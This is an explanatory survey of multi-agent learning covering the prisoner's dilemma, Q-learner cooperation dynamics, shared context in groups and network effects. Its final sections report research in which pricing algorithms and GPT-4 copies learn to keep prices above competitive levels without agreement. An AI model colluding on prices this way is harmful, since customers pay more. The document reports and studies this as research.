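# How learning algorithms come to cooperate or compete, and whether groups of them hold shared context

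## What learning agents are, and what shared context among them could be

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and changes how it chooses based on the results. A chess program is a learning agent if it plays thousands of games and comes to favour the moves that led to better results, but not if it follows a fixed rulebook, however well it plays. Researchers call the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions its "policy", so learning means changing the policy.

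Multi-agent learning is the study of several agents in one environment, at least one of which learns. Tuyls and Stone, in *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, include both colonies of very simple programs and small teams of elaborate ones. They require only some regularity over time, so that past experience helps predict what comes next. Each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, and the group may settle into cooperation or competition, or it may never stabilise. A further question is whether such a group can carry information that guides its behaviour but that no single member holds.

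### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

Much of the research on cooperation starts from a two-player game whose discovery most accounts credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. Stripped of the story, each player either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Tuyls and Stone use, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

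| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defection earns 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defection earns 1 instead of 0. A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most against the others' policies, so defection is the best response to either move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which earns each player 1, while mutual cooperation would earn each 3. This game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

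The exact numbers matter little as long as their order stays the same. Theorists usually also require mutual cooperation to give each player a higher average payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. That condition holds here, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

### The same game, played again and again

In early 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash wrote in response that a hundred rounds make a different game from a single round. In a repeated game a policy can depend on earlier rounds, so a player can answer defection by defecting and reward cooperation by cooperating.

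But repetition alone does not remove the dilemma. If both players know that the game lasts exactly a hundred rounds, both defect in the last round, because cooperating can't affect any later round. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninety-ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. (People rarely play like this; in long games of known length they behave much as they do when the length is unknown, except near the end.) Theorists therefore usually work with games that have no known last round. They use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written as gamma, that sets how much an agent values a reward one step later. A discount factor of 0.9 can mean that the next round's reward is worth nine tenths of the same reward now, or that the game has a nine in ten chance of continuing. The mathematics is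 nearly the same for both interpretations.

The best-known policy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat earns a discounted total of 30, while one who always defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 14. At a discount factor of 0.3, constant defection earns about 5.4 and cooperation about 4.3. The break-even point is two thirds, because just below it a player does best by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 in one round and 0 in the next. Above that point, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself, so two players who both follow it are in a cooperative Nash equilibrium.

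Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, meaning that its move depends only on what both players did in the last round. It became famous through the tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, in which programs submitted by game theorists played one another. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, then the second against a field of sixty-three entrants who had all seen the results of the first. However, it finished fourteenth out of fifty in a mid-2000s rerun that stayed close to Axelrod's design. It also does badly when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance of making the wrong move, one slip sets off a long chain of alternating defections, and over a long game their average payoff falls to that of two players choosing at random (2.25 in the table above).

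Another memory-one strategy, win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. If two players use it and one defects by accident, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperation. But this strategy does poorly in a population with many constant defectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeatedly notes that how well a strategy does depends on which others are present, and that no strategy is best in every population.

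### Why repetition does not settle the matter

According to the folk theorem of game theory, sufficiently patient players have a Nash equilibrium for every possible rate of mutual cooperation, from none of the rounds to all of them, so theory does not single out the cooperative outcome even for patient players. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, and so are two players who defect in every round regardless of history, because cooperating with an opponent who will defect anyway only loses a point.

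So repetition makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Two learning agents that both move towards best responses may settle on full cooperation, constant defection or something in between, and each of these can be stable. The outcome depends on the learning process: the policies the agents start with, how much they experiment, how fast they adjust and what they can remember. The folk theorem covers only the outcomes where they could settle, and does not guarantee that they will reach any of them.

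Some evidence suggests that learning can find good policies for this game when the opponents aren't also learning. Vincent Knight started a software library in 2015 that now holds about 230 strategies from the literature, and researchers have since trained small neural networks and other adjustable programs by playing them against these fixed strategies. The trained programs do well against many mixtures of opponents, and one of the networks would have outscored tit-for-tat in either of Axelrod's tournaments.

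### Learning while the others learn

Most agents in this field learn by reinforcement. The agent receives a reward, a number that rates how things turned out, rather than correct answers. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the estimated worth of the situation it is now in, discounted by a factor gamma. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another to find out whether it is better. For a single agent in a stable environment, mathematicians have proved that such methods converge on the best policy under suitable conditions.

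Those proofs assume that the same action always has the same result, or at least the same probability of each result. An independent learner is an agent that improves its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. If the other agents are learning too, that environment keeps changing. Suppose an agent's opponent cooperates nine times in ten. Defection then earns 4.6 a round on average, and the agent's estimate rises towards that figure. But the opponent is losing reward by cooperating, so it gradually learns to cooperate only one time in ten. Defection now earns 1.4 on average, and the agent's estimate is badly out of date, even though its own behaviour and the rules of the game haven't changed.

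The technical name for this is non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the problem from the point of view of a single agent, whose environment includes the other agents' policies. Even if the agent's own policy is fixed, its expected reward can change because others have updated theirs, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning no longer hold. This is worse than ordinary change, such as weather, because the agent's own learning is part of the cause. When it updates its policy, it changes what works for the other agents, and their adjustments then change what works for it.

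One way around the moving target is to use a single learner for the whole group. Panait and Luke, in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, explain this choice with robots that gather rock samples. A single learning process can adjust all the robots' behaviour at once and judge it by the total haul, so no learner has to adapt to another. But the number of combined states grows quickly, as two robots with 100 possible states each have 10,000 between them, and all the data must be brought together in one place. Having each robot learn for itself splits the problem into smaller pieces, but somebody has to decide how to divide the reward, and each robot's learning changes the conditions in which the others learn.

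### Changed weights and changed context

When a reinforcement learning agent is a neural network, training adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This is called weight learning, and it happens between episodes. What the agent has learned stays in the weights, so every copy of them includes it.

Large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, can also adapt without changes to their weights. When a model plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its input includes the record of earlier rounds. It may start to defect after the opponent defects several times in a row, then try cooperating again after an apology. This adaptation to the history within one episode is called in-context learning, and it is lost if the history is deleted.

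The border between in-context learning and reaction is blurry. Tit-for-tat also responds to history, but we wouldn't say it learns, because its rule is simple and never changes. Strictly speaking, the rule of a model with frozen weights never changes either. It is still reasonable to say that the model learns, because it can pick up a regularity in the opponent's play that nobody wrote into the rule in advance. Experiments are needed to establish how much of this happens in a given case. In-context learning also has the moving-target problem. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys this problem. Two models that both adapt to the transcript are adapting to each other, and they do so faster than two networks in training.

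The distinction also affects what a group has in common. Agents that run on the same language model have the same weights, so they agree on a great deal before they communicate. Anything else they come to share during an episode has to reach them through the input each one receives.

### Where shared context could sit

In Panait and Luke's definition of a multi-agent environment, an agent may lack information that others have. They argue that if every agent had complete and immediate access to the state of all the others, the agents would be little more than parts of one controller. Shared context is the information that the members of a group nevertheless use in common, and it could be held in at least three places.

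The simplest form of shared context is for each agent to have its own copy of the same information. People who share information in this way may or may not know that the others have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference with a woman who tells two men that she will be in town tomorrow. If she writes to each separately, both have the information, but neither has any reason to think that the other does. If she writes one message addressed to both, the information becomes common ground, so they can act on it together without checking that the other knows.

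The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of this idea in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. He grounded it in a shared basis, such as a conversation in which two people agreed to meet at noon. Each has the information that the conversation took place, and the conversation indicates to each that the other has this information too and that they will meet at noon. They therefore don't have to work through the endless series of beliefs in the more obvious definition, where both believe that they will meet, both believe that both believe it, and so on. Four levels of that series already give 30 separate propositions for two people and over 11,000 for ten, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

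The same entry follows Lewis in treating common ground as a property of sets of people, not of individuals. The mutual relation belongs to the pair, but each person knows the content, noon at the British Museum, and could write it down alone. Two simple learning agents may hold matching information without having common ground in Lewis's sense, because an ordinary independent learner estimates the reward from its own actions but does not represent what the other agent has learned.

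**A record outside the agents.** Agents can also leave information in their surroundings and read it there, as people do with a whiteboard and ants do with scent trails. This form of coordination is called stigmergy. No ant needs to remember the route, so in one sense no member of the group holds the context. But agents can inspect the record, and an agent that reads all of it holds all of it from then on.

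Shared context could lie in the combination of the agents' states. Suppose two agents hold one digit each, and the last digit of their sum opens a safe. If one digit was drawn uniformly at random and the other was then chosen to make the sum right, either digit alone leaves all ten possibilities equally likely, but the two together leave only one. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses the term synergy for information that several parts provide jointly but not individually. The opposite is redundancy, where each agent carries the same information on its own, as when every agent has a copy.

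### Transactive memory, the human precedent

Psychologists looked for group memory well before anyone looked for it among programs. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) starts from two ways computers can share memory: they can read from and write to the same memory bank, or each can have its own memory and store a directory of roughly what the others contain. Human brains have no common bank, so people have to use directories. For example, one partner remembers the bills, the other remembers the birthdays, and each knows what the other remembers. Wegner and colleagues call this transactive memory.

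To test it, they recruited 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences on seven topics, such as food, history and television, without talking and expecting a joint test. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which topics. Everyone then separately wrote down what they could recall, and a pair's score counted every item that either partner got right.

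When no topics were assigned, real couples recalled 31.40 items on average and pairs of strangers recalled 27.64. When the experimenters assigned the topics, couples recalled 23.75 and strangers 30.14. The couples' advantage in the first condition is slight, and Wegner and colleagues do not call it robust. The couples' lower recall with assigned topics is better evidence that they shared a scheme for dividing the topics, because an outside scheme should hurt only pairs that already had their own. Couples did appear to have one, since partners agreed about which of them knew more on 5.52 of the seven topics, compared with 4.04 for strangers and 3.5 by chance.

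Transactive memory is a precedent for context in the combination of states, but a weaker one than the safe, because each item is stored whole in somebody's memory and only the full collection is spread over the pair. It also depends on ordinary copied information, since both people need matching directories of who knows what. Still, *Collaborative Wayfinding*, a review of how people find their way together, describes groups that know well enough who knows what as capable of feats of memory beyond any individual.

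It is harder to say whether that amounts to a memory belonging to the group itself. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* reports an argument that it does, partly because the members are not interchangeable and the system stops working if some of them leave. Context copied to every member would survive such a loss, as would an outside record that nobody wiped. But depending on particular members doesn't show that a group has a memory of its own, because a group in which one member held all the information would also stop working if that member left.

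Of the three places, only the combination of states fully counts as context that no single agent holds. The outside record counts only until someone has read all of it. Showing that a group has such context would require comparing what can be learned from its members' states jointly with what can be learned from each one separately. This problem is unsolved even for human couples. *Transactive memory in small intimate groups*, a review of the research on couples, lists measuring genuine emergence among the core challenges that Wegner's theory still faces.

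## Two simple learners in the prisoner's dilemma

The simplest way to study agents that adapt to each other is to let two Q-learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The conditions for cooperation are easiest to work out in a version called the donation game. In each round, a player who cooperates gives up c to give the other player a larger benefit b, while defecting changes neither player's payoff. Each player therefore earns b − c if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses c and the other earns b. A player always earns c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does in that round.

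Suppose each learner observes what both players did in the last round. It can then be in four situations: both cooperated, only it cooperated, only the other cooperated, or both defected. For each situation, it keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, which makes eight estimates in all. A policy picks one of the two moves in each situation, so there are 16 policies per learner and 256 pairs of policies.

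### The Q-learning update

After each round the learner changes one of its eight numbers:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation before the move, a is the move, and Q(s, a) is the estimate of that move's value in that situation. The reward is r, and s′ is the situation after the round. max Q(s′, a′) is the higher of the two estimates in the new situation, and the discount factor γ reduces its weight. The bracket is the difference between a new estimate of the move's value, based on the last round, and the estimate currently in the table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the learner corrects in one update.

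Take b = 4, c = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 20, higher than the estimate for defecting. Both players cooperate again, and each receives a reward of 3. The reward plus the discounted estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 20 to 21, to 20.1. If both keep cooperating, the estimate keeps rising toward 30, where it would stop changing because 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.

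The exploration rate ε is the probability that the learner picks a move at random. Half of those picks match its policy's move, so it departs from its policy with probability ε/2.

### When cooperation is stable

The estimates stop changing, on average, when each one equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows, a condition called the Bellman equation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this equation to work out where two Q-learners can settle. They assume that both learners follow some policy, solve the equation for every estimate, and check whether the policy's move has the strictly higher value in all four situations. They prove that if it does, slow learners whose estimates start close to those values will on average move towards them. If the other move is better in even one situation, the learners move away from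 the policy.

If both learners use the same policy and rarely explore, only three policies pass this test. The table shows each policy's move after each kind of round, with the learner's own move listed first. It also includes tit-for-tat for comparison.

| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | D | C | C | C |
| C, D | D | D | D | D |
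| D, C | D | D | D | C |
| D, D | D | D | C | D |
| **Stable if** | always | γ > c/b | γ > c/(b − c) | never |

Grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again earns b − c in every round from then on, for a discounted total of (b − c)/(1 − γ). Defecting earns b once, and then both players defect for good and earn 0. Cooperation is better if (b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/b. After any of the other three outcomes, the opponent will defect from then on, so cooperating only loses c.

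Under win-stay, lose-shift, continued mutual cooperation is again worth V = (b − c)/(1 − γ). A player who defects after mutual cooperation earns b, then 0 in one round of mutual defection, and then cooperation resumes. Defecting is therefore worth b + γ²V, so cooperation is better if V > b + γ²V, which simplifies to γ > c/(b − c). The comparison after mutual defection is the same. After a mismatch, the opponent is about to defect, so cooperating would lose c and delay the return to mutual cooperation by a round.

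The two thresholds differ because the punishments differ in length. A defector gains c immediately in both cases, but it then loses b − c in every later round under grim trigger and only once under win-stay, lose-shift.

With b = 4 and c = 1, the thresholds are 1/4 for grim trigger and 1/3 for win-stay, lose-shift. At a discount factor of 0.3, which lies between them, steady cooperation is worth about 4.29. Defecting against grim trigger is worth 4, so cooperation holds, but defecting against win-stay, lose-shift is worth about 4.39, which is more than cooperating. With b = 2 and c = 1, the thresholds are 1/2 and 1. Since the discount factor must be below 1, win-stay, lose-shift cannot be stable in that game. The same is true with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the previous section, where a defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round.

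### Tit-for-tat, and what exploration does to grim trigger

Q-learners cannot settle on both playing tit-for-tat, even though the previous section described two tit-for-tat players as a cooperative Nash equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players never defect against each other, so what they would do after a defection does not affect their earnings, and a Nash equilibrium depends only on those earnings. But a Q-table also has entries for what to do after a defection, and exploration makes defections occur.

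Suppose b = 4, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, and an opponent playing tit-for-tat has just defected by accident while the learner cooperated. If the learner also plays tit-for-tat, it defects in response and the two then take turns exploiting each other, which is worth about 16.3 to the learner. If it cooperates instead, mutual cooperation resumes and is worth 30. Without exploration, the advantage of cooperating over defecting against tit-for-tat is (γb − c)/(1 − γ²) in all four situations. A learner therefore drifts towards always cooperating if γ is above c/b and towards always defecting if it is below. Always cooperating isn't stable either, because a player who defects against it saves c and isn't punished.

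(Tit-for-tat does turn up when the choice is among whole strategies. In another simulation by Geng and colleagues, agents learned which of 100 strategies to use. The population passed through always-defect and tit-for-tat to a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and then cycled among three strategies with cooperation staying close to complete.)

Exploration damages grim trigger partly because a single accidental defection ends cooperation until both players accidentally cooperate in the same round. At an exploration rate of 0.01, both do so about once in 40,000 rounds.

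The other is that exploration makes grim trigger's own punishment a mistake. A player who cooperates during the punishment phase gives up c, but with probability ε/2 the opponent cooperates by accident in the same round, which restores cooperation. If the discount factor γ is high enough, that chance is worth more than c, so defection is no longer the better move and grim trigger is not stable. For b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas that Geng and colleagues derive make grim trigger stable only for discount factors between about 0.29 and 0.93. Win-stay, lose-shift needs a discount factor above about 0.43 but has no upper limit, and it recovers from an accident within two rounds. This fits Geng and colleagues' simulation of the repeated game, which used b = 5, c = 1, a discount factor of 0.999 and exploration that fell to 0.01. Grim trigger is unstable at those settings, and the learners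 arrived at win-stay, lose-shift.

### Cooperation that comes from too little exploration

Learners can also cooperate when mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as it is for learners without memory. These learners have only one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, so they can't punish or reward anything. Geng and colleagues find that two of them can still keep cooperating most of the time if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.5 for b = 4 and c = 1 and about 0.29 for b = 2 and c = 1.

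This happens because a learner updates the estimate for its usual move often and the other estimate rarely. While both learners cooperate, each occasionally tries defection, and the estimate for defecting slowly climbs. Once it passes the estimate for cooperating, both switch to defection and their rewards fall. The estimate for defecting then drops quickly, because they update it almost every round. The estimate for cooperating hardly moves and still reflects the time when both cooperated, so it is soon higher again and both return to cooperation. With b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, cooperation has the higher estimate about 98% of the time.

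This pattern requires high enough starting estimates, and Geng and colleagues derive it for two learners whose starting estimates are identical. More exploration removes the pattern by keeping both estimates up to date. A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that learners have found a reason to cooperate. One check is whether defection would still earn more, given how the opponent responds. Defection would earn more here, but not against an opponent playing win-stay, lose-shift above that strategy's threshold.

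### Getting out of mutual defection

Always defecting is stable even when win-stay, lose-shift is also stable, and the Bellman equation does not show how learners would get from one strategy to the other.

Two learners can escape mutual defection by chance. Many learners collect a batch of experiences and update on the average. Suppose two defecting learners both happen to explore by cooperating in the same round. That round strongly affects their estimates of the value of cooperating if the batch is small, but hundreds of ordinary rounds dilute it if the batch is large. Geng and colleagues calculate that the random part of the update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the noise.

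To test the effect of batch size directly, they used a one-shot Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation is the best response to a cooperator. Learners that started out defecting moved to cooperation faster with smaller batches, while large batches kept them defecting. Noise can also end cooperation, but in this game leaving cooperation takes a much larger fluctuation than leaving defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, they showed only that learners starting from defection reached win-stay, lose-shift with batches of 64. They did not vary the batch size there, so it is plausible but untested that small batches were the reason.

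A second way out of mutual defection depends on the starting estimates. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that a Q-learner that starts with always-defect can reach win-stay, lose-shift without exploration. The starting estimates must be optimistic, meaning higher than what mutual defection delivers, but within certain bounds.

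The proof has three phases. To illustrate them, let b = 4, c = 1, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1. Suppose the learner's initial estimates are 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating after mutual defection, and 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. Defecting also has the higher estimate after a mismatch, so the learner defects after every outcome.

At first both players defect in every round and earn 0, so the estimate of 2 shrinks by 4% a round. After 17 rounds it drops below 1, so cooperating now has the higher estimate after mutual defection. The resulting policy, called lose-shift, cooperates after mutual defection and defects otherwise.

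The players now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Defecting after mutual cooperation brings no reward, because the other player defects too. After three such rounds, each player's estimate for defecting has fallen from 5 to about 3.96, just below the 4 for cooperating. From then on, each player cooperates after any round in which both made the same choice and still defects after a round in which their choices differed. This strategy is called win-stay, lose-shift. In the last phase both players cooperate in every round, and the estimate for cooperating rises from 4 towards its true value of 7.5.

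Each step depends on the bounds on the starting estimates. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had been below 0, the learner would never have tried it. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had been below about 2.8, the value of the alternating pattern at that point, the learner could have stayed in that pattern. In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, learners did not reach win-stay, lose-shift when one of the conditions failed.

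The result extends to learners that explore. If the learning rate and exploration rate are small enough, the learner reaches either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with high probability. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, lowering either rate made cooperation more likely, and no cooperation occurred at the highest exploration rate tested. A small neural network, whose starting estimates are not set by hand, was trained first against an opponent that moved at random and then against itself. It went from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift in about 6,000 steps.

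### One table or two

The proof relies on the strong assumption of self-play, in which both players act from the same Q-table. In the example above, the two players change their policy in the same round, so their moves always match and neither exploits the other. With separate tables, one learner might start cooperating slightly before the other, lose c each time it cooperates, and learn to stop.

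Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. They point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time. Those learners kept switching between several policies, of which win-stay, lose-shift was the most common on average.

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study this behaviour directly, using two learners that keep separate tables and explore at a rate that never falls. They are interested in it because programs that set prices, and may learn to keep them high, probably have to keep exploring as markets change. Since such learners never converge, Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time the learners spend in cooperative policies.

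Their explanation is based on the gap between a learner's two estimates in a situation. A learner changes its policy when random fluctuations reverse the order of the estimates. This happens more easily when the gap is small, so the policy with the larger gap should last longer. In the donation game with little exploration, the gap is c when both players always defect, and γ(b − c) − c in the matching situations of win-stay, lose-shift. With b = 4 and c = 1, the gap for always defecting is 1. The gap for win-stay, lose-shift is 1.7 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, which favours cooperation, but only 0.5 when γ is 0.5.

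Meylahn and Schäfer derive a boundary from a comparison of this kind and use it to predict whether cooperation will dominate. Across their simulations, the predictions had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.95 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The boundary is a heuristic, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that the shares of time settle down in the long run. Still, it helps explain how separate learners can cooperate without a shared table, fading exploration, or a model of how the other learns.

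### More neighbours

With more than two learners, it matters who plays whom. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and varied each one's number of neighbours from 1 to 12. In every round, a learner played the same move against all its neighbours, and it observed only how many of them had cooperated in the last round. The dilemma was mild, equivalent to a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1.

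Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. With one neighbour, the learners cooperated only when exploring. One likely reason is that they did not observe their own last move, so they couldn't represent win-stay, lose-shift. With 12 neighbours, they kept switching and rarely cooperated for more than one round at a time. Ku and colleagues attribute this to overload, because a learner with more neighbours has more situations to learn about and encounters each one less often. Even with three neighbours, cooperation was modest, and the average learner's estimates favoured defection in every situation.

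They found a similar peak, at four neighbours, in networks where a few hubs have very many connections. The hubs hardly cooperated. In older models, where agents copy successful neighbours, hubs usually sustain cooperation, so results about imitation don't carry over to agents that learn from their own rewards.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, also found that having many connections reduces cooperation. They gave each of 32 agents a neural network and had it play one randomly chosen neighbour at a time, with b five times c. In random graphs with more than about a fifth of the possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Son et al. suggest that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy twice in a row, so it seldom experiences the consequences of its last move. This has much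 the same effect as a lower discount factor.

When Son and colleagues rewired one type of graph without changing the number of links, mutual defection still became more common as the average path between two agents got shorter, so the number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation. They argue that defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour and reaches everyone sooner when paths are short.

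Geng and colleagues also find a limit on the size of group that can sustain full cooperation. In their game, each member who contributes pays a cost, and the group multiplies the contributions and shares the result equally. Defection can move the group into a state with a lower multiplier, and only unanimous cooperation restores the higher one. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and a discount factor close to 1, full cooperation is stable only in groups of four or fewer (the calculated threshold is 4.4). In a larger group, each member has less influence on whether the multiplier falls. They also found that learners in sparser networks reached cooperation sooner, which they attribute to smaller batches and noisier updates.

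### More information about the opponent

Whether information about an opponent helps depends on what the information describes. Geng and colleagues consider a population in which a player gets a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting, and each player sees its partner's reputation with probability q. Cooperating with partners who have a good reputation is stable if γq > c/b. This is grim trigger's condition with the discount factor multiplied by q, so the more often players see reputations, the less they need to value the future. The result is limited to agents that had to defect against partners with a bad reputation and learned only how to treat the others.

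Son and colleagues tested the effect of knowing who the opponent is. Agents could choose partners from the whole population and saw each candidate's last 1, 5 or 10 moves. In some runs, they also received a code that identified the candidate. When agents saw only the last move, adding the code reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions, well below the level without it. When they saw 5 or 10 moves, mutual cooperation was above 50% with the code and did not differ significantly from the level without it.

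Their explanation is that identity makes learning easier for defectors than for cooperators. A defector only needs to learn to exploit the one partner it has chosen, but many agents choose the same cooperator, which has to learn to retaliate against each of them separately. Without the code, an agent that learns to retaliate against a record of defection can do so against every opponent with that record.

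Mutual cooperation spread more slowly when agents saw a longer record of past moves. When they saw only one past move and no code, it spread within about 50,000 rounds, but with 5 or 10 moves it took about 100,000 to reach its peak. Defectors could not tell from a single cooperative move whether an agent cooperated unconditionally or would retaliate. With longer records they could, and they kept exploiting unconditional cooperators until most of those had learned to retaliate.

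## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Cooperation between learners can harm other people. Two shops that compete for the same customers are in a social dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other but both earn more if neither does. If they cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. Economists use the term tacit collusion for sellers keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Algorithmic collusion usually means that learning algorithms arrive at such prices although nobody designed them to. This definition covers high prices that result from learning for any reason, and researchers disagree about the reason.

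### The price-setting game

In the standard version of the game, two sellers with similar products set their prices at the same time, round after round. Each unit costs 1 to make. The first seller's share of the customers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The 0.25 sets how different the products seem to customers, and the smaller it is, the more customers a small price cut attracts. The seller's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Most of the experiments below use this formula with these numbers, so their prices are comparable.

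Researchers compare outcomes with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, about 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.22. (It is above cost because the products differ.) The monopoly price, about 1.93, is what a single owner of both firms would charge, and it earns each firm 0.34. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, their profits would be:

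| | Other charges 1.93 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price. A seller free to choose any price would earn even more, 0.41 for one round, by undercutting to about 1.66.

Consumer surplus is the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the two sellers' joint profit by 0.23 per round and lowers consumer surplus by 0.39. Buyers lose more than sellers gain because some customers stop buying.

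The usual measure of collusion is the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. If both sellers charge 1.80, each serves about 41% of the customers and earns 0.327, so the profit gain is about 0.9. The price is only 72% of the way from competitive to monopoly, but profit changes little near its peak, so sellers can get most of the monopoly profit without reaching the monopoly price. The profit gain also falls if prices go too high and customers leave, which a measure based on price alone would not show.

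### Q-learners that punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the founding experiment, in which Q-learners like those in the previous section set prices. Each learner chose from a fixed list of prices and observed both prices from the last round. It therefore kept an estimate for each price it could charge after each possible pair of last-round prices. The learners explored less over time, and learning counted as finished once their preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

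The learners consistently ended up charging more than the competitive price without communicating, even when the researchers made their costs or demand unequal. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one seller undercut the other, prices stayed low for a limited period and then gradually rose again. The learners returned to cooperating after the punishment, like win-stay, lose-shift and unlike grim trigger.

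It was unclear how much this mattered outside the laboratory. The final check that learning had stopped took 100,000 rounds by itself, which would take more than eleven years for a shop that changed its prices once an hour. Critics also pointed out that competitors could easily exploit such algorithms.

Some evidence from real markets comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), who studied profit margins at German petrol stations as the stations adopted pricing software. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, margins in two-station markets rose after both stations had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If the software were just better at finding a profitable price, a single adopter should have benefited too. This pattern fits collusion better, because a seller gains little from keeping its price high while its rival undercuts it. But margins alone don't show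 how the software would respond to a price cut.

### Language models as sellers

Language models remove the need for long training, because they can adapt in context from a record of past rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. In each round, each model received its production cost, a suggested upper limit on the price, the notes it had written to itself in the previous round, and a record of up to 100 past rounds. The record listed both sellers' prices, but only the model's own sales and profit. Fish and colleagues told each model to maximise long-run profit, but did not reveal the demand formula, mention collusion or say that its rival was a program.

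The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first version warned against actions that undermine profitability. The second stated that pricing below the competitor typically sells more, and encouraged the model to try risky or aggressive options. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were clearly higher with the first version, and profits came close to the monopoly level even though some prices were above the monopoly price. The reminder about undercutting added no new information, since copies of the model that had not received it also answered, when asked, that undercutting typically sells more.

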